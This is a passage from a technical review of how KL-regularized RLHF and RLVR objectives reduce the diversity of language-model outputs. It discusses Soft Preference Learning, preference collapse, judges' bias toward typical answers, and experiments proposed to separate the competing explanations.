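All three methods used KL regularization toward the pretrained model, so these gains did not require a different divergence. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO found between 17.6% and 43.9% of the answers, depending on the group size and the cap on the scaling. The main result uses the best combination of these settings.

The molecule results are harder to interpret. IPS-GRPO found 1,478 high-scoring molecules within 5,000 evaluations on one task, while REINVENT found about one. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests on a task of the same name, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 such molecules. The two groups probably set up the baseline or the task differently.

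Inverse probability scaling also needs a rule for deciding when two responses have the same outcome. If differently worded proofs counted as separate outcomes, each would appear once per group, every correct proof would get the same scaled reward, and the method would reduce to ordinary GRPO. Because probability is proportional to reward, many mediocre outcomes can also leave a good one with little probability. An outcome with a reward of 1 would have a probability of about 1% if there were also 1,000 outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each.

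### How training overweights majority preferences

In RLHF, unequal rewards often reflect disagreement between people. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate what happens to the minority view. As in the earlier DPO example, the RLHF target takes the odds that judges prefer one answer and raises them to the power 1/β.

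If 80% of judges prefer the first answer, the odds are 4 to 1. With a reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.1, they become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If the base model has no preference, the target gives the first answer 99.9999% of the probability. With a forward-KL penalty, the first answer gets 96.5% and the second gets 3.5%, less than a fifth of its 20% support among judges.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL regularizer. Yet without a regularizer, the majority answer would get 100% of the probability, so the KL term reduces the imbalance. Reverse KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy. The cross-entropy term discourages responses that are unlikely under the base model, and the entropy term encourages variety. Because a single coefficient, β, controls both terms, raising it to 1 would stop the exaggeration of preferences but also tie the model closely to its base.

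Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), weights the entropy and cross-entropy terms separately, by α and β. (This α is unrelated to the α-divergences.) The target becomes proportional to π₀^(β/α)·exp(r/α).

Suppose 80% of judges prefer one answer, but the base model gives it only 10% of the time. With standard RLHF, the target probability of that answer is 31% at β = 1 and 99.999% at β = 0.1. With SPL at α = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 76%, close to the 80% support among judges.

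Slocum and colleagues tested SPL against DPO on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. On all nine combinations of measures they tried, SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising DPO's sampling temperature. On hard grade-school mathematics problems, the best of 128 SPL answers beat the best of 128 DPO answers by 10%, and SPL needed 84 samples to match DPO's 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

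Matching the judges' proportions is not always desirable. For their chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which judges disagreed 37% of the time. Much of this disagreement may be random error, and they note that favoring the majority can then filter out noise. If 20% of judges prefer a wrong answer, few users would want the model to give that answer 20% of the time.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object to the base model's influence on the target. At β = 1, the RLHF target matches the proportions in which judges prefer two answers only if the base model gives both answers equal probability. If the base model strongly favors one, the target gives the other almost no probability, which they call preference collapse. They found that two responses to the same prompt often have very different base probabilities,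 possibly because longer texts are less probable. They also show that other f-divergences do not remove this bias, since their targets also multiply the base model's probabilities.

Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for responses that are reasonably likely under the base model, and keep the KL term for the rest. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this reduced their measure of mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but it did not make the text more varied. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the responses became more than twice as long.

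### Judges who prefer typical answers

The reward can also favor typical answers because judges prefer them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper on a method called Verbalized Sampling found that judges tend to prefer responses to which base models assign higher probability, even among equally correct responses. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would reward conventional text.

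Suppose typicality adds ε·log π₀(y) to each response's reward. Under reverse KL, this raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + ε/β. With ε and β both at 0.1, the power is 2, and a response that was 10 times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes 100 times as likely. MARA's bonus has the opposite sign and would offset this effect among answers above its threshold. Changing the divergence would not remove the bias, because any penalty under which probability increases with reward would still favor the typical response.

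Verbalized Sampling is meant to recover variety without further training. In the version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities, and then samples from the list. Asking for probabilities may add little. On simple questions in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o reached 90% coverage with up to 50 answers when the prompt just asked for all the answers, and 69% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With either prompt, a fine-tuned model can still list many answers, so a lack of variety across separate responses does not mean that it has lost the alternatives.

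Judges' preferences cannot explain the loss of diversity in RLVR, where a program scores the answers. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't involve these preferences either, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can leave a model's outputs less or more varied than its data, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

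*SAGE* reports that weakening the KL penalty or replacing reverse KL can raise pass@k, but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1. These changes alter the target, the strength of the penalty and the course of training all at once, so we cannot identify the cause from them.

It is better to start by measuring how varied the target distribution is. With 0-or-1 rewards, researchers can sample from the base model and discard the wrong answers. With graded rewards, they can weight each sample by exp(r/β). If the trained model is about as varied as the resulting samples, the target explains the loss of diversity. If it is much less varied, training failed to reach the target. When β is very small, one sample may carry almost all the weight. This makes the estimate unreliable, but it also suggests that the target is concentrated.

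If training is at fault, researchers could test whether reverse KL favors the narrower model. They would first fit a model to the reweighted samples with supervised training, then continue with the standard objective at the same β, using a correct gradient. If the model narrows and its score on the objective rises, reverse KL favors the narrower model within that model family. If the model narrows and its score falls, noise or another optimization fault is responsible. If it stays varied, the original run probably lost its diversity on the way from the base model.

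Kruszewski and colleagues propose a different test, not yet run, in which α rises gradually during training with α-DPG. This would move the fitting divergence from forward KL toward reverse KL. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path of training matters. If both models end up with the same coverage, the high-α optimum within the model family is the more likely cause of the lost diversity.

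The final stage would have to be long enough for the model to settle, since after only a few steps at high α it could keep its variety under either explanation. A lower final α, such as 0.9, would also be a fairer test of mode-seeking than 0.999, where the divergence measures little besides accuracy.
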